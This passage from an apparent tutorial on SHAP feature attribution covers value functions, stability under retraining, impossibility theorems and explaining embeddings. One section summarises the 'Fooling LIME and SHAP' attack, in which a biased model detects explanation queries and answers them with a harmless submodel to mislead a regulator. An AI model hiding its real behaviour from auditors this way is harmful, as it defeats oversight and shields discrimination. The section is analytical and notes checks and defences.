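Substituting −0.6 − φ<sub>good</sub> for φ<sub>not</sub> and setting the derivative to zero gives φ<sub>good</sub> = 0.15 and φ<sub>not</sub> = −0.75, as before. But the fit is poor, missing the score of each single word by 0.65, half the interaction. A reader could tell from these errors that the two numbers leave something out, but a standard chart doesn't show the errors.

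KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values if it uses every set of inputs. In practice it uses a sample of these sets, so its results are estimates too. Lundberg and Lee compared it with order sampling on two decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times, and found that KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations for the same accuracy. One tree used only 3 of its 100 features, which suited their version of the regression because it favoured values of zero.

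Both approaches work with any model because they need only its outputs. Other methods use the internal structure of a particular kind of model, such as a decision tree or neural network. Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms in all and describe the model-specific ones as significantly faster.

### The shortcut for linear models

For a linear model, *f*(*x*) = *c* + Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>, nobody needs to sample anything. With the interventional value function, learning feature *i* replaces its background average, mean<sub>i</sub>, with its actual value and leaves every other term alone:

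$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=w_i x_i-w_i\,\text{mean}_i$$

This difference is the same for every set *S*, so its average is also the same:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\text{mean}_i)$$

In a linear model, if a feature has a weight of 3, a value of 0.08 and an average of 0.02, its SHAP value is 3 × (0.08 − 0.02) = 0.18. Using the feature averages as a fixed baseline gives the same answer. The conditional version generally doesn't, because knowing one feature's value can change the expected values of the others.

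The base value is *c* + Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>mean<sub>j</sub>. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives it as the constant alone, but then the values would add up to the output only if Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>mean<sub>j</sub> were zero.

The tutorial's logistic regression is linear until its last step, which converts a sum (the log-odds) into a probability. The shortcut is exact for the log-odds but not for the probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but one of 0.95 only to 0.98, so a feature's effect on the probability depends on the other features. Charts should be labeled to show whether their SHAP values are for the log-odds or the probability.

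To explain the probe's log-odds, then, SHAP needs only the probe's weights, the review's embedding and the average embedding.

### Reading a summary chart

SHAP values explain one prediction at a time. A summary chart combines them over many inputs to show which features the model relies on most. In the common "beeswarm" version, each row is a feature and each dot is one input. The dot's horizontal position is that feature's SHAP value for that input. The feature raised the output if the dot is to the right of zero and lowered it if the dot is to the left. The colour shows whether the feature's own value was high or low. A simpler version replaces each row's dots with a bar.

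The usual ranking orders the rows by the average size of the SHAP values, ignoring their signs. For *m* inputs, the score of feature *i* is

$$I_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl|\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr|$$

This score is an average of values that are themselves averages over all the orders of the features. The ranking therefore tends to place features that have a small effect on every input above features that have a large effect on a few. For example, if one feature shifts the output by 0.2, up or down, for all 200 inputs, and another shifts it by 2 for ten inputs and by nothing for the rest, the first scores 0.2 and the second 0.1, although the second has ten times the effect on those ten inputs. The ranking also depends on which inputs are in the sample.

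For a linear model, a feature's score is the size of its weight multiplied by the average distance of its values from their mean. A feature with a weight of 3 and an average distance of 0.04 scores 0.12, so it outranks a feature with a weight of 5 and an average distance of 0.02, which scores 0.10. A feature can therefore rank high because its weight is large or just because its values vary widely.

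In a linear model's chart, the colours in each row always run in order from one end to the other, because the SHAP value rises or falls steadily with the feature's value. If the inputs in the chart resemble the background data, each row also has dots on both sides of zero, so a feature that pushes some reviews towards "negative" pushes others towards "positive".

In other models, dots of the same colour can appear far apart in one row, which means the feature's effect depends on the other features. In a collection of short texts scored by the "not good" model, "good" would have a dot at +0.8 for each text without "not" and at +0.15 for each text with it. The spread suggests that "good" interacts with another word, but the row doesn't show which one.

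A chart of the top twenty features can also leave out most of what the model does. If the top twenty of 384 features had an average score of 0.10 and the other 364 had an average of 0.03, the chart would show scores totaling 2.0 and omit about 10.9.

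## How stable and faithful are SHAP values?

Two people can explain the same prediction with SHAP and get different values. Their programs may have sampled different feature orders, they may have chosen different value functions, or one of them may have retrained the model. More computation fixes only the differences caused by sampling.

| What varies | Does more computation remove the difference? |
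|---|---|
| The sampled orders or sets of features | Yes, gradually |
| The baseline or value function | No, because each choice defines a different quantity |
| The trained model | No, though training many models shows how large the variation is |

Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because an explanation method can return the same values on every run and still misrepresent how the model works.

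### Sampling error

Interactions between features increase sampling error, as in the "not good" example. With conditional SHAP, correlated features increase it too, even in a model with no interactions.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) estimated SHAP values for the model *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + 3*x*<sub>3</sub> at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. When the features were independent, every order of adding them gave the same contributions of 1, 2 and 3, so there was no sampling error. The more strongly the features were correlated, the more samples the estimates needed.

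An example in which only *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> are correlated, with a correlation of 0.8, shows why. Learning that *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 raises the expected value of *x*<sub>3</sub> from 0 to 0.8, so *x*<sub>2</sub> contributes 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 if it comes first. If *x*<sub>3</sub> comes first, part of the effect of *x*<sub>2</sub> has already been credited to *x*<sub>3</sub>, and *x*<sub>2</sub> adds only 0.4. The Shapley value is the average, 2.4, but an estimate from 100 random orders would typically be off by 0.2. Reducing that error to 0.02 would take 10,000 orders.

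The background examples are also a sample. Suppose a linear probe gives a dimension a weight of 3, and the dimension's standard deviation is 0.05. With 100 background examples, their estimate of the dimension's mean is typically off by 0.005, which shifts the SHAP value by 0.015. The shift is the same for every input, and rerunning SHAP with the same background won't reveal it.

According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), computing Shapley values for large text classifiers takes too many model evaluations to be practical. The paper proposes training a second model to predict the values directly, which is much faster and keeps the results stable. But a trained predictor can make the same mistake every time, so even stable predictions have to be checked against accurately computed values.

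SHAP values that add up to the model's output can still change when they are recomputed with new samples. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical explanation system, reports SHAP values that added up almost exactly, but across 30 runs the resampled SHAP vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity differ by about 28% of their length, which is enough to reorder features with similar scores.

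### A feature and its copy

No amount of sampling settles the next disagreement. Suppose a model outputs *x*<sub>1</sub> and ignores *x*<sub>2</sub>, but *x*<sub>2</sub> always equals *x*<sub>1</sub> in the data. Both are 1 in half the examples and −1 in the other half, so their mean is 0. For the input (1, 1), the two value functions give:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
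| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1 |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional and conditional versions differ only when *x*<sub>2</sub> alone is known. The interventional version replaces *x*<sub>1</sub> with its values in the background data, which average 0. The conditional version sets *x*<sub>1</sub> to 1, because *x*<sub>1</sub> must be 1 when *x*<sub>2</sub> is.

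Under the interventional version, *x*<sub>1</sub> contributes 1 in either order and *x*<sub>2</sub> contributes nothing, so the exact SHAP values are (1, 0). Under the conditional version, whichever feature comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging the two orders gives exact values of (0.5, 0.5).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the same case with values of 0 and 1 and argue that the interventional answer is right. They treat the model as a system whose inputs cause its output. The interventional value function finds the effect of one input by setting it to a chosen value while the others keep their usual distribution. This requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world, because only the numbers that go into the model are changed.

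Janzing and colleagues also wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve Lundberg and Lee's approximation to the conditional version. They thought the supposed approximation, the interventional version, was already the right quantity.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to the conditional version because it gives half the credit to *x*<sub>2</sub>, a feature the model doesn't use. This doesn't violate Shapley's axiom that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because the axiom applies to the game, not the model. In the conditional game, *x*<sub>2</sub> adds something, because knowing it changes the expected output from 0 to 1. They want the rule to apply to the model, so that an unused feature always gets 0.

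In one example using data from 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. In a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to use a feature that it ignores.

Estimating conditional SHAP directly from the data has another problem. If every feature value in an example is unique, knowing any one of them identifies the example, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. SHAP averages over all orders, so every feature ends up with the same share. An embedding of 384 continuous dimensions could easily meet this condition, and each dimension would then get 1/384 of the total, regardless of the probe's weights. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this, but the results then depend on how close values must be to count as a match.

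Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, which lets the user specify what the input is compared with. For example, an explanation for someone refused a loan could use a baseline applicant of the same age. Age would then get no credit, and the explanation would focus on things the applicant can change. However, the user has to choose the baseline, and often no choice is clearly best.

### True to the model or true to the data

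Chen and colleagues argue that interventional and conditional SHAP are both legitimate because they suit different questions. Interventional SHAP credits only the features the model uses, so they call it "true to the model". They call conditional SHAP "true to the data" because it spreads credit among features that carry the same information.

In their first test, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether people would default on loans. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster. No other ranking could have done better, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly its interventional SHAP value. The test therefore illustrates what interventional SHAP values measure, but it isn't independent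 evidence that they are the better explanation.

Their second, more informative test used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it also credited genes that the lasso had left out.

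But Chen and colleagues got results similar to those of conditional SHAP by applying interventional SHAP to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight among correlated features. Training the elastic net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional SHAP values took six hours. To learn about the data, it may be easier to change the model than the value function.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third value function, in which setting a feature also changes the features it causes. If two features are correlated only because they share a cause, the causal values equal the interventional ones. The dimensions of a finished embedding seem to fit this case best, since the model computes them all from the same text.

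Papers use these terms differently, which makes their results harder to compare, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), for example, "interventional" means a version that follows the causal structure of the data, and "random" means what most of the works above call interventional.

### Retraining the model

The copied feature also shows why retraining can change an explanation. Three models could make identical predictions on all the data:

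| Model | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

A training run might produce any of these models, and you couldn't tell them apart by test accuracy. Interventional SHAP values correctly reflect whichever model was trained, so when they change, it is because the model has changed.

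Conditional SHAP avoids this only when the copy is perfect. Suppose the two features have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. For the input (1, 1), the conditional values are (0.6, 0.4) if the model uses *x*<sub>1</sub> and (0.4, 0.6) if it uses *x*<sub>2</sub>. The gap is smaller than with interventional SHAP, but the ranking still reverses.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no single ranking can at once agree with every model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. The four-line proof is hard to dispute, but its practical importance depends on how often retrained models disagree. They report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets.

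Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP values. They also give a formula for the number of models needed to tell two features apart. If Δ is the average gap between the features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from one model to another, the number is

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, this comes to 17 models. The number grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, so a very small gap is best reported as a tie. The averaged scores describe what the training procedure tends to produce, so someone auditing one model still needs that model's own scores.

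The preprint needs some caution because it wrongly describes earlier work as proving that an attribution method can't be both complete and linear, when SHAP is both. Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, which verifies the deductions but not the survey of datasets.

How much retraining changes SHAP values depends on the model. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, has one best solution for a given training set, and it splits the weight equally between identical features. Retraining with a new random seed should therefore change almost nothing. Training on different reviews, or on a rotated version of the embeddings, can still change the weights.

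### Inputs that never occur

Interventional SHAP has a weakness of its own. To explain the input (1, 1) in the copied-feature example, it runs the model on (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which never occur in the data. Training does little to control what a model does with such inputs.

For example, the model 11*x*<sub>1</sub> − 10*x*<sub>2</sub> gives the same output as the model *x*<sub>1</sub> whenever the two features are equal. If they are always equal in real data, switching from *x*<sub>1</sub> to 11*x*<sub>1</sub> − 10*x*<sub>2</sub> leaves every prediction on that data unchanged, but changes the interventional SHAP values for (1, 1) from (1, 0) to (11, −10). The new values are true to the model, since its output would change sharply if the features differed. They are much less convincing as an explanation of why the model gave this output for a real input.

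Mixed inputs are also unrealistic when the features are embedding dimensions. Every all-minilm vector has length 1, but replacing half the dimensions with zeros would leave a vector of length about 0.7. This doesn't matter for a linear probe, because its formula is the same everywhere, but a neural network trained only on vectors of length 1 might behave oddly on shorter ones.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) looks for value functions between the two versions, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) restricts the interventional version to the region where real data lies. But any such correction can hide which feature the model reads. The models *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are identical on every realistic input, so a method that uses only realistic inputs can't tell them apart.

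### A model that hides its bias

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that exploits unrealistic inputs. In its scenario, a company wants to use a discriminatory model but has to let a regulator test it. The regulator can run the model but can't see inside it.

The disguised model has three parts. One is biased and decides based only on race or gender, while another decides from a harmless feature. The third is a detector trained to tell real records from the artificial mixtures that SHAP creates. The model uses the detector to send real records to the biased part and artificial ones to the harmless part. SHAP gets most of its information from artificial records, so the harmless feature seems to drive the decisions.

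Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets. They used KernelSHAP with ten typical records as the background, and a random forest as the detector. In this table, "hidden" means that the attack moved SHAP's top ranking away from the sensitive feature:

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Hidden, with one harmless feature | Hidden, with two | Agreement with the biased part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
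| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | Race | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | Race | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit (1,000 applicants) | Gender | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

The disguise worked less well with two harmless features. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP values must add up to the output, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out. The detector also mistook some real records for artificial ones. As a result, the disguised model disagreed with the biased one on a quarter of the test records in the crime data.

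The attack shows that a clean SHAP chart isn't enough to certify a model whose supplier has a reason to cheat. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces models disguised in this way. You can still check a disguised model simply by comparing its decisions for real people of different races or genders. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt at a defence against the attack.

### Do the axioms suit explanation?

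According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Kumar and colleagues (2020) object in principle to using Shapley values to explain models because the existence of two value functions is an irreconcilable problem. This objection assumes that an attribution should have a single right answer. Chen and colleagues reply that the two value functions answer different questions, so their answers don't need reconciling. That is a good reply when the user has specified the question, but readers can't tell which question was asked from a chart labelled only "SHAP value".

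Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values satisfy their three conditions, but Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. In it, a model multiplies three features, each equal to 1, and a missing feature almost always counts as 0. Adding the features in one fixed order meets the three conditions but gives all the credit to the last feature, whereas Shapley values give each feature a third. Restoring Shapley's symmetry axiom rules out such alternatives, so the error has little practical effect.

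Chen and Guo defend Shapley values by adding axioms that match what experts expect. Under one axiom, a word's attribution must not be negative if using that word instead of its baseline word never lowers the text's score, whatever the rest of the text. They prove that fixed-baseline Shapley values satisfy this axiom, and the high value for "strong" in their sentence about earnings is consistent with it.

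The axiom's guarantee covers only simple cases. For example, it doesn't apply to the word "good", which raises the score on its own but lowers it after "not". Chen and Guo hope that a method that behaves well in clear cases will also do so in complicated ones, which is reasonable but unproven.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more serious objection. It examines whether someone who sees only a feature's SHAP value can predict how changing that feature would affect the model's output, for example whether raising an applicant's credit score would improve their chance of a loan.

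Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the credit it would get alone.

A one-feature example shows why these properties cause trouble. Let the feature's value be 1 and its baseline be 0, and compare three models made of straight-line segments:

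| Feature value | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 (input) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

By completeness, the SHAP value is 1 − 0 = 1 in all three models. But a small increase in the feature raises model A's output, lowers model B's and leaves model C's unchanged. The SHAP value compares two distant points, so it can't show whether the output is rising or falling at either of them.

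Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that no rule based only on the attributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing for every model in the class. Someone who guesses "increasing" with probability *p* is right with probability *p* when the model is increasing and 1 − *p* when it is decreasing, so the two probabilities sum to 1.

The theorem assumes that the features are continuous, that the baseline data include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is flexible enough to bend sharply, as ordinary neural networks are. It also concerns the worst case, so a method could fail for some models and still work for most. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP could also fail on average, both for randomly chosen polynomials and on eight standard datasets.

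Linear models are an exception, so the theorem doesn't apply to the film-review probe's log-odds. Even there, the sign of a SHAP value doesn't show whether raising a dimension would raise or lower the output. If a dimension has a weight of −3, a value of −0.04 and a mean of 0.02, its SHAP value is +0.18, yet raising it would lower the output. A reader who also knows the dimension's value and mean can recover the weight.

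One reply to the theorem is that SHAP is only meant to divide the difference between an output and a baseline among the features, which it does correctly for all three models in the table. This is a fair defence of the method, but many users read more into the values than that. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that takes Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

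*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) accepts that SHAP values are uninformative without some assumption about the model, but argues that a guarantee of local stability makes them informative. Local stability means roughly that similar inputs get similar values. Users rarely have such a guarantee, so the paper recommends looking at many SHAP values together. For example, people of almost the same age can get values with opposite signs. Even when many values are viewed together, the pattern can mislead if the features interact.

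Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of defining the question and testing it by running the model many times. For example, someone who wants to know what happens when a feature rises can raise it and see how the model's output changes.

### Irrelevant features that get credit

SHAP can also give credit to a feature that is logically irrelevant to a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is irrelevant if every sufficient set that contains it would still be sufficient without it. According to Caraker and colleagues, Huang and Marques-Silva showed that SHAP can rank features wrongly in models with yes-or-no inputs.

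A two-feature illustration is enough to show credit going to an irrelevant feature. The model outputs 1 unless *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0 and *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1, and all four inputs are equally common. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing *x*<sub>1</sub> guarantees that output and fixing *x*<sub>2</sub> does not, so *x*<sub>2</sub> is irrelevant. The average outputs are:

| Known features | Average output | Is the output guaranteed? |
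|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | No |
| *x*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | Yes |
| *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0.5 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes |

The SHAP values are 0.375 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and −0.125 for *x*<sub>2</sub>. Because the features are independent, the interventional and conditional versions give the same values, so choosing between them doesn't help.

A different value function fixes this problem. If a set of features scores 1 when it guarantees the output and 0 when it doesn't, the feature that guarantees the output gets a Shapley value of 1 and the other gets 0. So the error comes from averaging the outputs, not from Shapley's formula. But checking whether features guarantee an output means considering every possible input, which is very hard for a large network. The Shapley values also no longer add up to the difference between the output and its average.

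The original −0.125 is also defensible, because the model does use *x*<sub>2</sub>, and learning that *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 makes an output of 1 less likely if *x*<sub>1</sub> is still unknown. The value correctly measures *x*<sub>2</sub>'s share of the change in the average output, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that this prediction depended on *x*<sub>2</sub>.

### When methods disagree

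Other attribution methods give different attributions for the same model and baseline. Integrated gradients, for example, moves all the features steadily from their baseline values to their input values and adds up each one's effect along the way, whereas SHAP switches them one at a time.

Take a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with an input of (5, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight path, the second feature is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, (0, 1). With SHAP, neither feature changes the output until both are present, so each gets 0.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi use this example but print 2.5 and −1.5 for the Shapley values, which doesn't match their formula.)

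The axioms can't settle this, because Sundararajan and Najmi show that each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, and the lists differ by a single axiom. SHAP's list requires that if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it never lowers its attribution. The other list requires that when the model depends only on the sum of the features, each feature gets credit in proportion to its value.

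Disagreement between explanation methods can still be useful. Slack and colleagues built models to fool LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of an input, and these did not fool SHAP. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods may share a flaw, such as relying on unrealistic inputs.

### Tests on language models

According to *llmSHAP* (2025), Shapley values can't be applied straightforwardly to language models. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the value of a given set of features can vary. Always choosing the most probable next word removes this variation, but the explanation then applies only to the model used that way.

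Retraining doesn't always change the explanation much. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared explanations from groups of 100 equivalent models, all fine-tuned to 100% accuracy on a simple task. The explanations were almost identical when one word determined the answer and the training texts kept their normal word order. Shuffling the words during training made them slightly less stable. These explanations came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network, so the results may not carry over to SHAP.

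In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found much less stability. They gave three open models cybersecurity questions, each with six supporting passages, and used four attribution methods to rank the passages. One, TokenShapley, combines Shapley-style values with a nearest-neighbour search, so it isn't standard SHAP either. They then fine-tuned the models on material that included three of the six passages and ranked the passages again.

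The measure used to compare the rankings gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, and TokenShapley's from 0.42 to 0.46. Two random rankings of six passages would score roughly 0.3, so little of the original order remained.

Which method looked best also depended on the test. On Qwen3-8B, TokenShapley came last at predicting how removing passages would affect the model's answers to a set of general questions, but when each method picked its top three passages for the cybersecurity questions, it came first on a score that combines stable rankings with finding the passages the model needed to answer correctly.

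Once a model has learned the facts in a passage, it can answer without the passage, so a faithful attribution to that passage should fall. Trinh and colleagues regard the changed rankings as a failure because the passage still supports the answer. Their result is a problem for anyone using attributions to find supporting evidence, but less of a problem for someone studying what this particular model relied on.

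## What can SHAP explain when the output is an embedding?

SHAP divides one number among a model's inputs, but an embedding model returns hundreds of numbers. The film-review tutorial avoids this problem by using the embedding's 384 dimensions as inputs and the probe's score as the output. Someone who wants to know how a review's words affect its embedding has to use the words as inputs and reduce the 384 output dimensions to one number.

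The usual ways of doing this all multiply the embedding *f*(*x*) by a fixed vector *a*, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products:

$$a\cdot f(x)=\sum_j a_j f_j(x)$$

As an illustration, take a toy model that adds up word vectors. "Terrible" is (0.6, 0), "film" is (0, 0.8) and an empty text is (0, 0), so "terrible film" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Each word's SHAP value is then its own vector multiplied by *a*:

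| Number to explain | Question it answers | *a* | "terrible" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second coordinate | Which words raise this coordinate? | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.80 |
| Similarity to the text's own original embedding | Which words keep the embedding where it is? | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Similarity to "great film" | Which words make these two texts similar? | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.36 | 0.64 |
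| Average similarity to negative reviews minus that to positive ones | Which words make the text more like the negative reviews? | (1, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| A probe's log-odds of "negative" | Which words raise the probe's score? | (3, 0.5) | 1.80 | 0.40 |

The text and the model are the same in every row, and all ten values are correct, but "film" gets more credit than "terrible" in the first three rows and less in the last two.

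Real models don't simply add up word vectors, but Shapley's linearity axiom still connects the choices. If φ<sub>i</sub>(*f*<sub>j</sub>) is the SHAP value of word *i* for coordinate *j*, then

$$\phi_i(a\cdot f)=\sum_j a_j\,\phi_i(f_j)$$

A table with one row per word and one column per coordinate would therefore be enough to answer all five questions. This works for cosine similarity if the model scales its embeddings to length 1, as all-minilm does. Like all SHAP values, the results depend on the baseline.

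### One coordinate

A single coordinate of the embedding is the simplest output to explain with SHAP, but usually the least informative. Rotating all the embeddings together would leave every distance and similarity unchanged but would change the coordinates and their SHAP values.

In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) tested variational autoencoders that should have been easier to interpret. These networks compress an image into a few coordinates and rebuild it from them, and their training also encouraged each coordinate to capture a separate property. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 models on handwritten digits and 120 on simple shapes. They computed attributions with Gradient SHAP, a fast gradient-based approximation, and chose the model from each group whose coordinates had the least similar attributions.

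Even in these models, the attributions were hard to interpret. One coordinate of the digit model was sensitive to one image but not to a similar one. One coordinate of the shape model depended on the inside of a square in one image and only on its edges in another.

Increasing the pressure to separate the properties did not reliably separate the attributions either, and for the shapes it made them more alike. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that a shape's position and size both affect the pixels at its edges, so two coordinates with different meanings can depend on the same pixels. An attribution map shows where the relevant pixels are, but that is often not enough to tell what a coordinate represents.

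### Similarity to the original embedding

Crabbé and van der Schaar instead explain the similarity between an input's original embedding and its embedding after SHAP replaces some of its features. They got the idea from classifiers. To explain all of a classifier's outputs at once, one can weight the attributions for each class by its predicted probability and add them up. For an embedding, they weight the attributions for each coordinate by the coordinate's value. By linearity, this is the same as explaining the inner product

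$$g_x(\tilde x)=\langle f(x),f(\tilde x)\rangle=\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(\tilde x)$$

The original input *x* stays fixed, and *x̃* is the altered version. They call the resulting scores "label-free" because nobody has to choose a class or coordinate. If *b*<sub>i</sub> is the score of feature *i*, the scores add up to

$$\sum_i b_i=\lVert f(x)\rVert^2-b_0$$

With SHAP, *b*<sub>0</sub> is the average of *g*<sub>x</sub> over the background data. For example, if a review's embedding has length 1 and an average similarity of 0.2 to the background texts, the scores of its words add up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change the scores, because it doesn't change inner products.

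The paper's main test used three encoders, for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. Replacing the features with the highest scores moved the embedding much farther than replacing random features, and the first few replacements had the largest effect. This is a useful check that the method works, but the test measures almost the same thing as the scores, so success was likely.

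Crabbé and van der Schaar also used the scores to compare encoders trained on the same digits for different tasks, such as removing noise or filling in missing parts. The correlations between different encoders' attribution maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. They conclude that the tasks do not produce interchangeable embeddings. The comparison would be more convincing if it included the correlation between two encoders trained for the same task, since retraining alone can change attributions.

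### Similarity to a reference set

A label-free score can't show whether a word makes a review look negative or just makes it look like a film review. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user specify the comparison. The user picks a corpus *C* of examples that share some property and a set of *m* contrasting examples *z*<sub>k</sub>, which they call the foil. The number to explain is

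$$\gamma(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\bigl(f(x),f(c)\bigr)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos\bigl(f(x),f(z_k)\bigr)$$

Any attribution method that needs a single output, including KernelSHAP, can then divide γ among the features of *x*.

Lin and colleagues prove that γ measures how far the input's embedding, scaled to length 1, points along one direction. That direction is the average of the scaled corpus embeddings minus the average of the scaled foil embeddings. With negative reviews as the corpus and positive reviews as the foil, the direction runs from the average positive review to the average negative one. γ is in effect a linear probe whose only training is computing two averages. A logistic regression can do better when dimensions are correlated, but it needs more labelled examples. Lin and colleagues found that about 20 corpus images gave much the same results as 100, and that even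 one could work well.

Their main experiment used three image models. They removed an image's most important pixels by blurring them, and tracked the probability that a linear classifier gave to the corpus class. In a deletion test, good attributions make the probability fall quickly, so a low average is better. An insertion test adds the most important pixels first, so a high average is better. These are the results for Gradient SHAP on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

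| Image and corpus | Number explained | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Label-free similarity | 0.500 | 0.244 |
| Same class | Corpus minus foil | 0.508 | 0.211 |
| Same class | None (random scores) | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| Different classes | Label-free similarity | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| Different classes | Corpus minus foil | 0.122 | 0.045 |
| Different classes | None (random scores) | 0.070 | 0.070 |

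When the image belonged to the corpus class, the label-free and contrastive targets did almost equally well on insertion, and the contrastive target did better on deletion. When the image belonged to another class, the label-free scores did worse than random ones. This is expected, because label-free scores show which pixels make an image similar to itself, and in a dog picture those are mostly not the pixels that make it look like a cat.

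Because it uses the classifier, this test is better than measuring γ itself, which Lin and colleagues also did. They acknowledge that their method's success on γ is unsurprising, since γ is what the method explains.

Lin and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, a model that puts images and captions in one embedding space, so a caption can serve as the corpus. With the captions "This is a photo of a bee" and "This is a photo of a flower", the attributions highlighted the bee rather than the flower. These examples are persuasive but hand-picked.

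Lin and colleagues point out that the method can't explain a property the model hasn't learned. It would still return a number for every word or pixel, so it makes sense to check first, for example with a probe, that the embeddings separate the corpus from the foil.

### Why similarity depends on pairs of words

Explaining the similarity between two texts raises another problem. Suppose the first text's embedding is a sum of word vectors *u*<sub>i</sub> and the second's is a sum of word vectors *v*<sub>j</sub>. Their inner product is

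$$\Bigl(\sum_i u_i\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\sum_j v_j\Bigr)=\sum_i\sum_j u_i\cdot v_j$$

Every term on the right belongs to a pair of words, one from each text. In a transformer, each word's vector also depends on the surrounding words, but the final step still multiplies the two texts' embeddings.

For example, suppose two models both give "bad coffee" and "awful coffee" a similarity of 0.8. In the first model, the pairs contribute:

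| | "awful" | "coffee" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "coffee" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the second model, they contribute:

| | "awful" | "coffee" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "coffee" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

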